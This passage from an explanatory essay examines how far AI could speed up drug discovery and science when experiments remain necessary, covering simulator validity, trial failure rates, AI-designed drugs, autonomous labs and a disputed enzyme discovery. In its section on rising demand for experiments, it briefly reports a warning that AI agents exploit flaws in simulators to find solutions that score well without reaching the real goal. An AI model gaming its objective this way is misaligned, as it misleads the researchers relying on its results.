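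A large enough gain in speed can still make up for low validity. A surrogate that ran 10,000 times as fast could score ten million candidates instead of 1,000. At $r = 0.4$, the expected benefit would then be 2.12, as good as raising $r$ to 0.65 and scoring only 1,000. Scannell and Bosley find that extra speed helps most when the filter is already good and suitable candidates are very rare.

Antibiotic discovery is an example of a test's validity mattering more than its speed. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) reports that tests of a few hundred compounds in infected animals in the 1930s were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins around 2000. To cure an infected mouse, a compound must reach the bacteria, get inside them and spare the mouse, and sticking to a purified protein doesn't show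 that it can do any of these.

The same argument may help explain why drugs became so expensive to discover. Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research per approved drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation, even though DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster and chemists learned to make hundreds of times more compounds a year. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best tests became redundant once they had led to good drugs. Good models of stomach acid, for example, led to good ulcer drugs, and researchers moved on to diseases for which they had worse tests. This is a hypothesis, and stricter regulation and competition from older drugs probably contributed too.

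Many drug simulators predict the result of a laboratory test, not benefit to patients, and this limits their predictive validity. Suppose binding measured in a laboratory correlates with benefit at 0.4, and a simulator's predictions correlate with the measured binding at 0.74, about as well as the best binding predictors do on public benchmarks. If the simulator knows nothing else about benefit, its own $r$ is

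$$0.74 \times 0.4 \approx 0.30$$

Making the simulator perfect at predicting binding would raise $r$ only to 0.4. To raise $r$ further, a simulator would have to predict something closer to what happens in a patient.

Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second filter can make the choices worse if it mostly agrees with the first but correlates poorly with benefit. In another of their examples, where one candidate in ten is good, a single filter with $r = 0.9$ finds a good one for every 14 candidates screened. Three filters in a row with $r = 0.6$ each need 70 candidates to find a good one, and more of the candidates they pass are bad.

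### Limits of the calculation

Nobody knows the $r$ of most filters. Measuring it properly would require giving people a representative sample of candidates, including ones the filter rejected. Scannell and colleagues estimate that confidently distinguishing an $r$ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take a sample in the hundreds, yet they calculate that the difference could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug entering trials. They recommend judging a filter by how closely it reproduces the relevant biology. A superintelligent system could probably judge this much better than people do, but it would have the same shortage of trial results to check its judgements against.

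The formula also assumes that $r$ is the same for ordinary and exceptional candidates. But a search through millions of compounds tends to pick out those that the simulator mistakenly overrates. For instance, Boltz-2 and a slower simulation hardly agreed at all about Boltz-2's top 100 compounds. Benefit also may not follow a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, though not always, got similar results.

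However, the calculation understates the value of speed because it models discovery as choosing from a fixed list. Chemists use each round of results to design the next compounds, and a fast simulator lets them go through many more rounds.

### Where drugs fail in trials

The trade group BIO and two partners tracked drugs through US development from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that went on to the next stage |
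|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 52% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 29% |
| Phase III | Does the benefit hold up in a larger trial? | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

Multiplying the four gives about 8%, so more than nine in ten drugs that entered trials never reached patients, even though all had passed laboratory and animal tests.

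Drugs fail most often in phase II because it is usually the first good test of whether they help against the disease. A molecule can bind to its target exactly as predicted and still fail because the target has little effect on the disease, because the body compensates through another pathway, or because the disease had done its damage before treatment began. Researchers at the University of Michigan attributed 40–50% of failures between 2010 and 2017 to lack of efficacy and about 30% to side effects. They attributed another 10–15% to poor drug-like properties, such as weak absorption, and the remaining 10% or so to commercial or strategic reasons.

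Today's binding simulators are most relevant to drug-like properties and to side effects from binding to the wrong protein. A simulator would need a model of the disease to predict efficacy, and virtual cells might eventually supply part of that model.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best-known count of results for AI-discovered drugs is *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024), from the consulting firm BCG. According to IntuitionLabs, it found a success rate of 80–90% in phase I and roughly 40% in phase II. In phase I, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded. If each drug had had the usual 52% chance of success, a result that good would happen by luck less than once in 1,000 tries. But the drugs were not a random sample, as they included repurposed ones that may already have had a safety record.

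The phase II result came from only ten drugs, four of which succeeded. If the true success rate were 29%, the industry average, four or more of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time. The count is therefore very weak evidence that AI-discovered molecules are more likely to work, though it is good evidence that they are safe enough to continue testing.

If AI-discovered drugs kept an 85% success rate in phase I and matched the industry average at every later stage, about 13% of those entering trials would reach patients. That would be a substantial improvement on the industry average of 8%, but most would still fail.

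Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a more ambitious case because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico's software analysed data from scarred tissue and picked out a protein called TNIK, which few researchers had considered for this disease. Other software then designed molecules to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

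*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial in 71 patients in China, which compared three dosing schedules with a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to test safety. Patients who took the highest daily dose all at once could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

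The groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so the uncertainty is large. AJMC, a medical news outlet, gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. These imply a difference of about 119 millilitres between the groups, with an interval from roughly −10 to 250. The result is promising, but the interval includes zero, so the drug may have had no effect. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still considers the drug's efficacy unconfirmed.

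In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase III trial that will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company skipped the usual intermediate trial in China. Even so, human trials had taken more than four years when phase III began, well over twice as long as finding the candidate.

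Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further. Chemists at Nimbus and Schrödinger designed it with the help of free-energy perturbation, and Takeda, which now owns it, reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two phase III trials. It is one of the best examples of simulation contributing to a drug that works in patients, though whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable, since the software mainly simulates physics.

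Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, in August 2025 after two patients died from causes linked to the treatment.

### Better molecules and better targets

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Researchers already knew that people with certain TYK2 variants have a lower risk of psoriasis, and in 2022 regulators had approved another TYK2 blocker. Simulation therefore helped to find a good molecule for a target that others had shown to be right. Rentosertib's phase III trial will test whether AI can also choose a good target.

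Improving the choice of target can't make up for a bad molecule, or the reverse. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of drug projects have the right target, and half of those find a good enough molecule. Then one project in eight succeeds. Perfect molecules would raise this to one in four, and perfect targets would raise it to one in two. The high rate of failure for lack of efficacy suggests that target choice is the larger problem in many diseases.

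Human genetics is one of the few methods known to improve the choice of drug targets. Scannell and colleagues cite evidence that projects with genetic support are roughly twice as likely to succeed. The support is strongest when a change in a single gene causes a condition closely resembling the one the drug should treat. Vertex and Regeneron concentrate on diseases with unusually strong genetic evidence, according to Drug Target Review. An AI system could search genetic data for such targets without a new experiment, because the effects of inherited gene differences are something like the results of a trial. However, common diseases often involve many genes that each have a small effect.

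Choosing which patients to enrol in a trial is a related problem. Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* describes an effort to learn from tumour samples which patients will respond to a particular drug. If only one patient in five responds, the average effect in a trial of unselected patients is a fifth of the effect in responders, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants as a trial of responders alone.

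### Dose choice and modelled control groups

Simulation can make some parts of a trial shorter or smaller. Developers already use it to choose doses. If a patient takes a dose $D$ every $\tau$ hours, the average concentration in the blood settles at

$$C = \frac{F\,D}{CL \times \tau}$$

where $F$ is the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood and $CL$, the clearance, is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. If kidney disease halves a patient's clearance, the same dose produces twice the concentration, so the model suggests halving the dose. In 2018 the FDA allowed doctors to give the cancer drug nivolumab every four weeks instead of every two, mainly because of this kind of modelling. The developers could skip a new trial of patient outcomes because they already had a large amount of data on how blood levels related to benefit and harm.

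Models of past patients can also reduce the size of the control group. A model trained on earlier trials predicts how each new participant would do without the drug, and statisticians compare the actual results with those predictions. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is $R$, the trial needs only $1 - R^2$ times the usual number of participants, or 25% fewer when $R = 0.5$. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn. The trial still assigns treatments at random, so a bad model may fail to reduce the number of participants but doesn't make a useless drug look effective.

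Replacing the control group entirely is riskier. Past patients may have been sicker or had worse care, the same problem as in the hospital example. Regulators accept such comparisons mainly when a disease is rare and its course is predictable. In 2017 the FDA approved cerliponase alfa for a fatal childhood brain disease after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated ones from earlier records.

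No simulator today can reliably predict a rare harm that researchers haven't already linked to a known mechanism. By the same rule as for a simulator's failures, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 patients without a single case to be reasonably sure that a side effect occurs in fewer than one in 10,000. Developers normally discover such harms only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

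### Fewer animal tests

Animal tests also predict human results imperfectly. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (2023) cites a study in which only about a third of highly cited animal findings held up in randomised human trials. In 2006 the antibody TGN1412 caused organ failure in all six volunteers who received it, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Researchers later found that certain immune cells in the monkeys lacked the protein that the antibody activates in people.

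In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception rather than the norm in drug safety testing within three to five years. The plan began with antibodies because they often act differently in animals than in people. The proposed replacements include computer models of toxicity, human cells grown into miniature organs, and safety records from countries where people already take the drug. Congress had made the change possible in 2022 by removing the legal requirement for animal tests. In December 2025 the agency issued draft guidance under which developers of many antibodies could shorten or skip the usual six-month studies in monkeys.

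Two of the proposed replacements use new measurements on human cells or existing patient data, so the plan only partly replaces experiments with simulation. It does lower the standard for simulation, since a computer model needs to predict human toxicity only as well as animal tests do. Human trials would follow whichever was used.

### Large effects and slow outcomes

An article in Transformer (2026), a publication about AI, argues that superintelligence could not quickly cure cancer by thinking alone. No collection of data on cancer compares with the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. Measuring the contents of a tumour cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell evolve. The results that matter most, such as how long patients live, also take the longest to collect. At the time of writing, no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market.

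Amodei accepts that trials are slow but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. A typical new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worthwhile. His argument has a simple mathematical basis. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs about

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

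patients in each group, where $\delta$ is the average effect and $\sigma$ is how much patients typically vary. If the effect is a fifth of $\sigma$, the trial needs about 400 patients per group. If it is four-fifths of $\sigma$, 25 are enough. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year for a drug that works very well.

He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised after about nine months. They also show the limits of the argument, since even a very effective vaccine needed a large trial. Pfizer's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but its trial enrolled more than 43,000 people because only a small fraction of them would catch the disease within a few months.

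Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to demonstrate success. Her main example is osteoporosis, in which bones become fragile. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their responses to drugs predict the effects in people so well that 83.7% of phase III osteoporosis trials succeed. Companies still aren't investing heavily, and only two drugs are in late-stage development, because a phase III trial takes 10,000–16,000 people and three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

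The trials are large because fractures are uncommon. If 1% of untreated patients would break a hip during a trial and a drug prevents 40% of those fractures, showing the effect takes about 8,000 patients per group. A drug that prevented every hip fracture would need about 800 per group, so Amodei is right that a large effect makes the trial much smaller. But the trial would still have to last long enough for fractures to occur in the untreated group.

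Teslo and Amodei both want trials to use earlier signs of benefit, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find these signs in existing data, though Transformer points out that the data needed to confirm them come largely from the slow trials they are meant to replace. Records of untreated people can show that a sign predicts an outcome, but not that a drug which improves the sign will improve the outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but in a randomised trial two of them more than doubled the death rate.

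## How much faster science could go when experiments remain

Science would still need experiments even after AI systems could out-think people, partly because some outcomes, such as broken hips and deaths from heart disease, are slow to appear. But it could go much faster than it does now, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much.

### The speed-up formula

Suppose that experiments take up a share $f$ of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. AI makes the thinking $a$ times faster, simulation removes a share $s$ of the experiments, and the remaining experiments run $g$ times faster. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

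$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-f}{a} + \dfrac{f(1-s)}{g}}$$

Engineers call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it speeds up. The table shows results for $a = 100$, which would cut a year of thinking to less than four days.

| | Experiments take 20% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments unchanged | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
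| Simulation removes half | 9.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Simulation removes 90% | 36 | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Simulation removes half, and the rest run five times faster | 36 | 15.6 | 11.0 |

If experiments take 60% of a project's time and don't change, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only 1.7 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would do hardly any better. The last two rows match because both leave a tenth of the original experimental time. A simulator that removes half the experiments can therefore save as much time as one that removes 90%, if the laboratory runs the remaining half five times faster.

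Nobody has a good measurement of $f$ for science as a whole, and it varies widely between fields. In pure mathematics it is zero, so the whole project speeds up as much as the thinking does. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, in which mathematicians look for the largest network where no point has more than a set number of links and any two points are within a set number of steps of each other. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem, and its log shows 192 new records across 80 of them in 2026, up to 7 October. He cautions that the log is incomplete for earlier years and doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

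The formula assumes that nobody thinks while an experiment is running. But a biologist may read papers while cells grow, and an AI that read them 100 times faster would save no time. It also assumes that simulation takes no time and that the project needs no new experiments.

Calculating the speedup from the share of experiments replaced assumes that simulation removes long experiments as readily as short ones. Suppose a project has nine tests that take a week each and a final study that takes 51 weeks. A simulator that replaced the nine short tests would remove 90% of the experiments but only 15% of the experimental time. If experiments took 60% of the project's time and AI did the rest of the work 100 times faster, the project would go 1.9 times faster, rather than the 15.6 times expected if 90% of the experimental time were removed. Drug discovery looks closer to this example, because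 simulators are best at predicting the results of quick laboratory tests, such as those that measure binding.

### Experiments that have to follow one another

More laboratories let scientists run more experiments at once, but they don't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a project needs $n$ rounds of experiments and each round lasts a time $L$, the project takes at least

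$$T_{\min} = nL$$

however many experiments run in parallel within a round. Ten rounds of a three-month mouse study take two and a half years, even if the thinking between them takes no time at all.

A superintelligent system could try to reduce the number of rounds, for example by running more tests in each. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of 1,000 possible doses is the lowest that kills a bacterium. With $m$ tests in a round, each round narrows the range by a factor of $m+1$.

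| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 |

Fewer rounds require more tests, but a simulator can reduce the number needed. If it could reliably narrow the answer to ten of the doses, nine tests in a single round would be enough. The experiment would still be necessary, but it would take one round instead of three.

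Another way is to make each attempt more likely to work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the average number needed is $1/p$, so raising $p$ from 10% to 50% cuts the average from ten to two. Trying several designs at once also helps, unless they all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that over 20% of the proteins designed by two of its models attached to their targets. At that rate, a batch of 11 independent designs would have about a 91% chance of including at least one that worked. But the success rate ranged from zero to 90% across the 15 targets. When every design for a target fails, more of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the designer probably needs another round with a different approach.

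Better interpretation of results can also save rounds of experiments. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their data on T cells treated with 2-DG, a modified sugar that interferes with how cells use glucose. The model offered insights that the experts had missed and suggested follow-up experiments that held up in the laboratory. The immunologists expect such models to reduce the resources spent on negative results by ruling out, on a computer, lines of research that would fail. This single favourable case doesn't show how often such suggestions fail.

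New tools can shorten series of experimental steps that once seemed fixed. Biologists used to breed mice over several generations to produce animals with several altered genes. Since 2013, they have been able to use CRISPR to alter more than one gene in an embryo in a single step.

### Published estimates

Amodei's forecast of 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years amounts to roughly a tenfold speed-up. He thinks biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries together arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR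 in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

That delay came partly from a lack of data and experiments. Biologists recognised in 2005 that some of the DNA between the CRISPR repeats came from viruses, after they had sequenced enough viruses to compare it with. They then needed laboratory work to learn how the system cuts DNA.

If experiments take 60% of the time and thinking becomes 100 times faster, a tenfold overall speed-up requires experiments to take 16% as long as they do now. That could happen if simulation replaced half of them and the rest ran about three times faster. Amodei didn't derive his tenfold figure this way, and he was describing a whole field, which can also make progress by running more projects at once.

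Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years, which would be at least as fast on average. He argues that some successive rounds of experiments are unavoidable because they teach scientists things that nobody could deduce. If a round takes three months, one year has room for only four, however many projects run in parallel, while ten years has room for 40.

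In *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay for Asimov Press, McCarty argues that Amodei's forecast depends on much faster experiments and better data, but he gives no estimate of his own. Nearly all molecular biologists have to copy pieces of DNA and put them into cells, which takes up to a week. They make the copies in the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best. A salt-marsh bacterium called *Vibrio natriegens* divides every 9.4 minutes, so it could grow from one cell to a billion, about 30 divisions, in under five hours instead of ten. McCarty thinks that faster growth, or copying DNA without living cells, could save a day or two per experiment. People could make many such improvements without advanced AI.

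Other delays are harder to plan for. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose lab took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling one of its projects. A better reasoner might have suspected the gasket sooner, but only if a person or a sensor had noticed an oily residue in the dish.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Economists have often put more weight on bottlenecks. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have argued that growth may depend less on the tasks people do well than on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. A standard formula from economics expresses what is in dispute:

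$$Y = \left[(1-f)\,a^{\rho} + f\,e^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the rate of progress, $a$ is the amount of thinking and $e$ is the amount of experimenting, all relative to today. The number $\rho$ sets how easily thinking can replace experiments. When $\rho = -1$, this formula gives the same result as the speed-up formula. In the next table, $f = 0.6$ and the amount of experimenting stays at today's level.

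| How easily thinking replaces experiments | 100 times more thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| With difficulty ($\rho = -1$) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| More easily ($\rho = -0.2$) | 4.0 | 12.9 |
| More easily still ($\rho$ close to 0) | 6.3 | No limit |

MIRI's view that a good thinker can often do without a test amounts to claiming that $\rho$ is well above −1. Nobody knows its value for biology. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers' work can substitute for computing power in AI research, where the experiments are computer runs. Their data suggested that it substitutes easily under one version of the model and hardly at all under another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI systems.

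### The Human Genome Project

MIRI uses the Human Genome Project as an example of how intelligent people find and remove bottlenecks. Its planners expected the project to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. According to MIRI, researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment.

Finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a speed-up of only 1.15. The change of pace within the project was much greater. If researchers had read 80% of the genome in two years and the other 20% in the previous 11, their rate would have risen 22-fold. (The burst actually came earlier than MIRI suggests, since the draft that researchers announced in June 2000 already covered about 90% of the genome.)

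The gain came largely from better measurement. Newer machines read DNA in thin tubes instead of slabs of gel that technicians had to prepare by hand, and the big laboratories ran large numbers of them. Competition from Celera, a company founded in 1998, also pushed the public project to move faster. Better computation helped too. Celera broke the genome into random pieces and used software to fit them together, which avoided much of the laboratory work of mapping where each piece belonged. But nobody could have worked out the sequence by reasoning alone, because evolution could have produced countless others.

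The project is therefore better evidence for faster experiments than for simulation. It still supports MIRI's broader argument, since a superintelligent system could design better instruments. Better instruments can make experiments much cheaper. By McCarty's figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021, a factor of about 140,000.

Sequencing is an unusually favourable case, however, because machines can read millions of pieces of DNA at once, without needing the result from one to read another. The price of making DNA has fallen only about 200-fold in 25 years, and McCarty reports that it has been flat or rising since 2020. The length of many drug trials depends on how quickly a disease develops, which better instruments can't change.

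### Autonomous laboratories

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, which could make each experiment faster and shorten the wait between rounds. King traces the idea to two of his own robots, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes, and King says it was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Eve applied a similar approach to early drug discovery.

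OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have since connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using cell machinery without living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of reactions, the robots mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the previous best, while the amount of protein per litre rose 27%.

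R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months, and Blotnick's *Ginkgo Bioworks' Autonomous Laboratory Driven by OpenAI's GPT-5 Achieves 40% Improvement* reports that it ran them in six rounds. Each round therefore took about a month and covered about 6,000 reactions. A cell-free reaction usually takes hours, so most of the month probably went on preparing materials, running the batches and planning. If each round took a day, all six would take less than a week. The cost of ingredients may also limit the pace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, it becomes the limiting factor because an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

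The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says the results are measurable but the limitations are significant. The two companies ran and reported the work themselves, and the headline figures are for one well-studied protein whose glow makes its amount easy to measure. DeBardeleben expects autonomous laboratories to be most useful where people can standardise the samples, methods and instruments, and less useful for unique observations or work at large facilities.

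Investors expect autonomous laboratories to spread. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded to discover materials, and Lila Sciences, which also works on biology and chemistry, had each raised at least $300 million by the end of 2025. This funding reflects investors' hopes and doesn't show how fast the laboratories work.

In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a catalyst mixture six times as active as the ones it started with. In 2025 Keith Brown's group at Boston University reviewed published comparisons and found that software that learned from earlier results typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler method, such as choosing at random. If that cut experimental time to a sixth, and thinking were again 100 times faster, a project that spent 60% of its time on experiments would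 go 9.6 times faster. But a good chemist doesn't choose at random, so the gain over people is probably smaller. Working faster can also produce more mistakes, as the dispute over the A-Lab's new materials suggests.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's biology laboratory. The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria and consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a neighbouring gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats like those in CRISPR. Anthropic credits the discovery to Claude agents working with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

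*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of this kind of enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. A month is about 33 times as long as 21.5 hours, so this part of the work may have gone tens of times faster.

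The laboratory work had no comparable speed-up. Human scientists did all the experiments and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules. They had not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those molecules, and nobody knew what the system does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and turning it into useful knowledge.

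Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. Information about it might have reached the model through training, but he thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggested. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that Anthropic's paper had six authors, four of whom were senior molecular biologists and experts in the field.

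The dispute affects how much the search shows about faster thinking. If the agents drew on Mestre's work or on detailed guidance, the 21.5 hours leave out a lot of earlier human thought. The dispute does little to change the need for experiments. Either way, the agents could search quickly because biologists had already sequenced the DNA, and finding out what the system does will take more laboratory work.

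### Rising demand for experiments

Better AI could also increase the number of experiments scientists want to run, partly because simulators need measurements for training and validation. If validating a simulator takes 3,000 measurements and the simulator then saves each project 50 experiments, the savings match the 3,000 measurements only after 60 projects. That is worthwhile for a question that comes up constantly, such as whether a compound binds to a protein, but not for one that comes up once. DeBardeleben expects both new measurements and well-kept old ones to become more valuable as people run more simulations, because measurements show where simulation results can be trusted.

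A powerful search makes validation harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at exploiting flaws in a simulator, finding solutions that score well without achieving the real goal. The designs that look best in simulation may therefore need the most careful testing. The researchers recommend using simulations as filters but not treating them as equivalent to experiments.

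Cheap hypotheses also create more candidates to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and its scientists used to propose 200. AI agents now propose 20,000, and a simulator rejects 90% of them. The laboratory has 2,000 ideas to test, ten times as many as before, even though simulation removed most of the candidates. If the number of ideas grows by a factor $h$ and simulation removes a share $s$, the demand for experiments changes by a factor of

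$$h(1-s)$$

which is greater than 1 whenever $h$ is greater than $1/(1-s)$. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Tomašev and colleagues expect automated hypothesis generation to shift the backlog to laboratory testing unless institutions change how they manage and fund it. AI research may offer an early sign of rising demand for experiments. DeBardeleben cites OpenAI's report that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, and that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record. Those experiments run on computers, however, and extra computing power may explain part of the increase.

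A longer queue doesn't slow the laboratory, which still runs 100 tests a year. If the simulator ranks ideas even moderately well, those tests will be better chosen than before. But the highest-ranked ideas may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, so DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn it. More computing may not produce the new idea that's needed. He describes a system that generated hypotheses for up to 2,000 iterations. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped getting further from its starting point.

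Capable AI should also make it easier to choose experiments and check conclusions, since both involve reasoning. DeBardeleben considers this a serious objection to his argument that evidence will become the main constraint. He answers that evidence will still be a constraint wherever a conclusion depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

In medicine, volunteers may be scarce. Tomašev and colleagues warn that more personalised treatments could divide patients into smaller groups, making it harder to recruit enough people for each trial. But a trial restricted to patients who respond to a drug needs far fewer participants, and the number needed can fall faster than the number available. Recruitment would then be easier, provided doctors could tell in advance who would respond.
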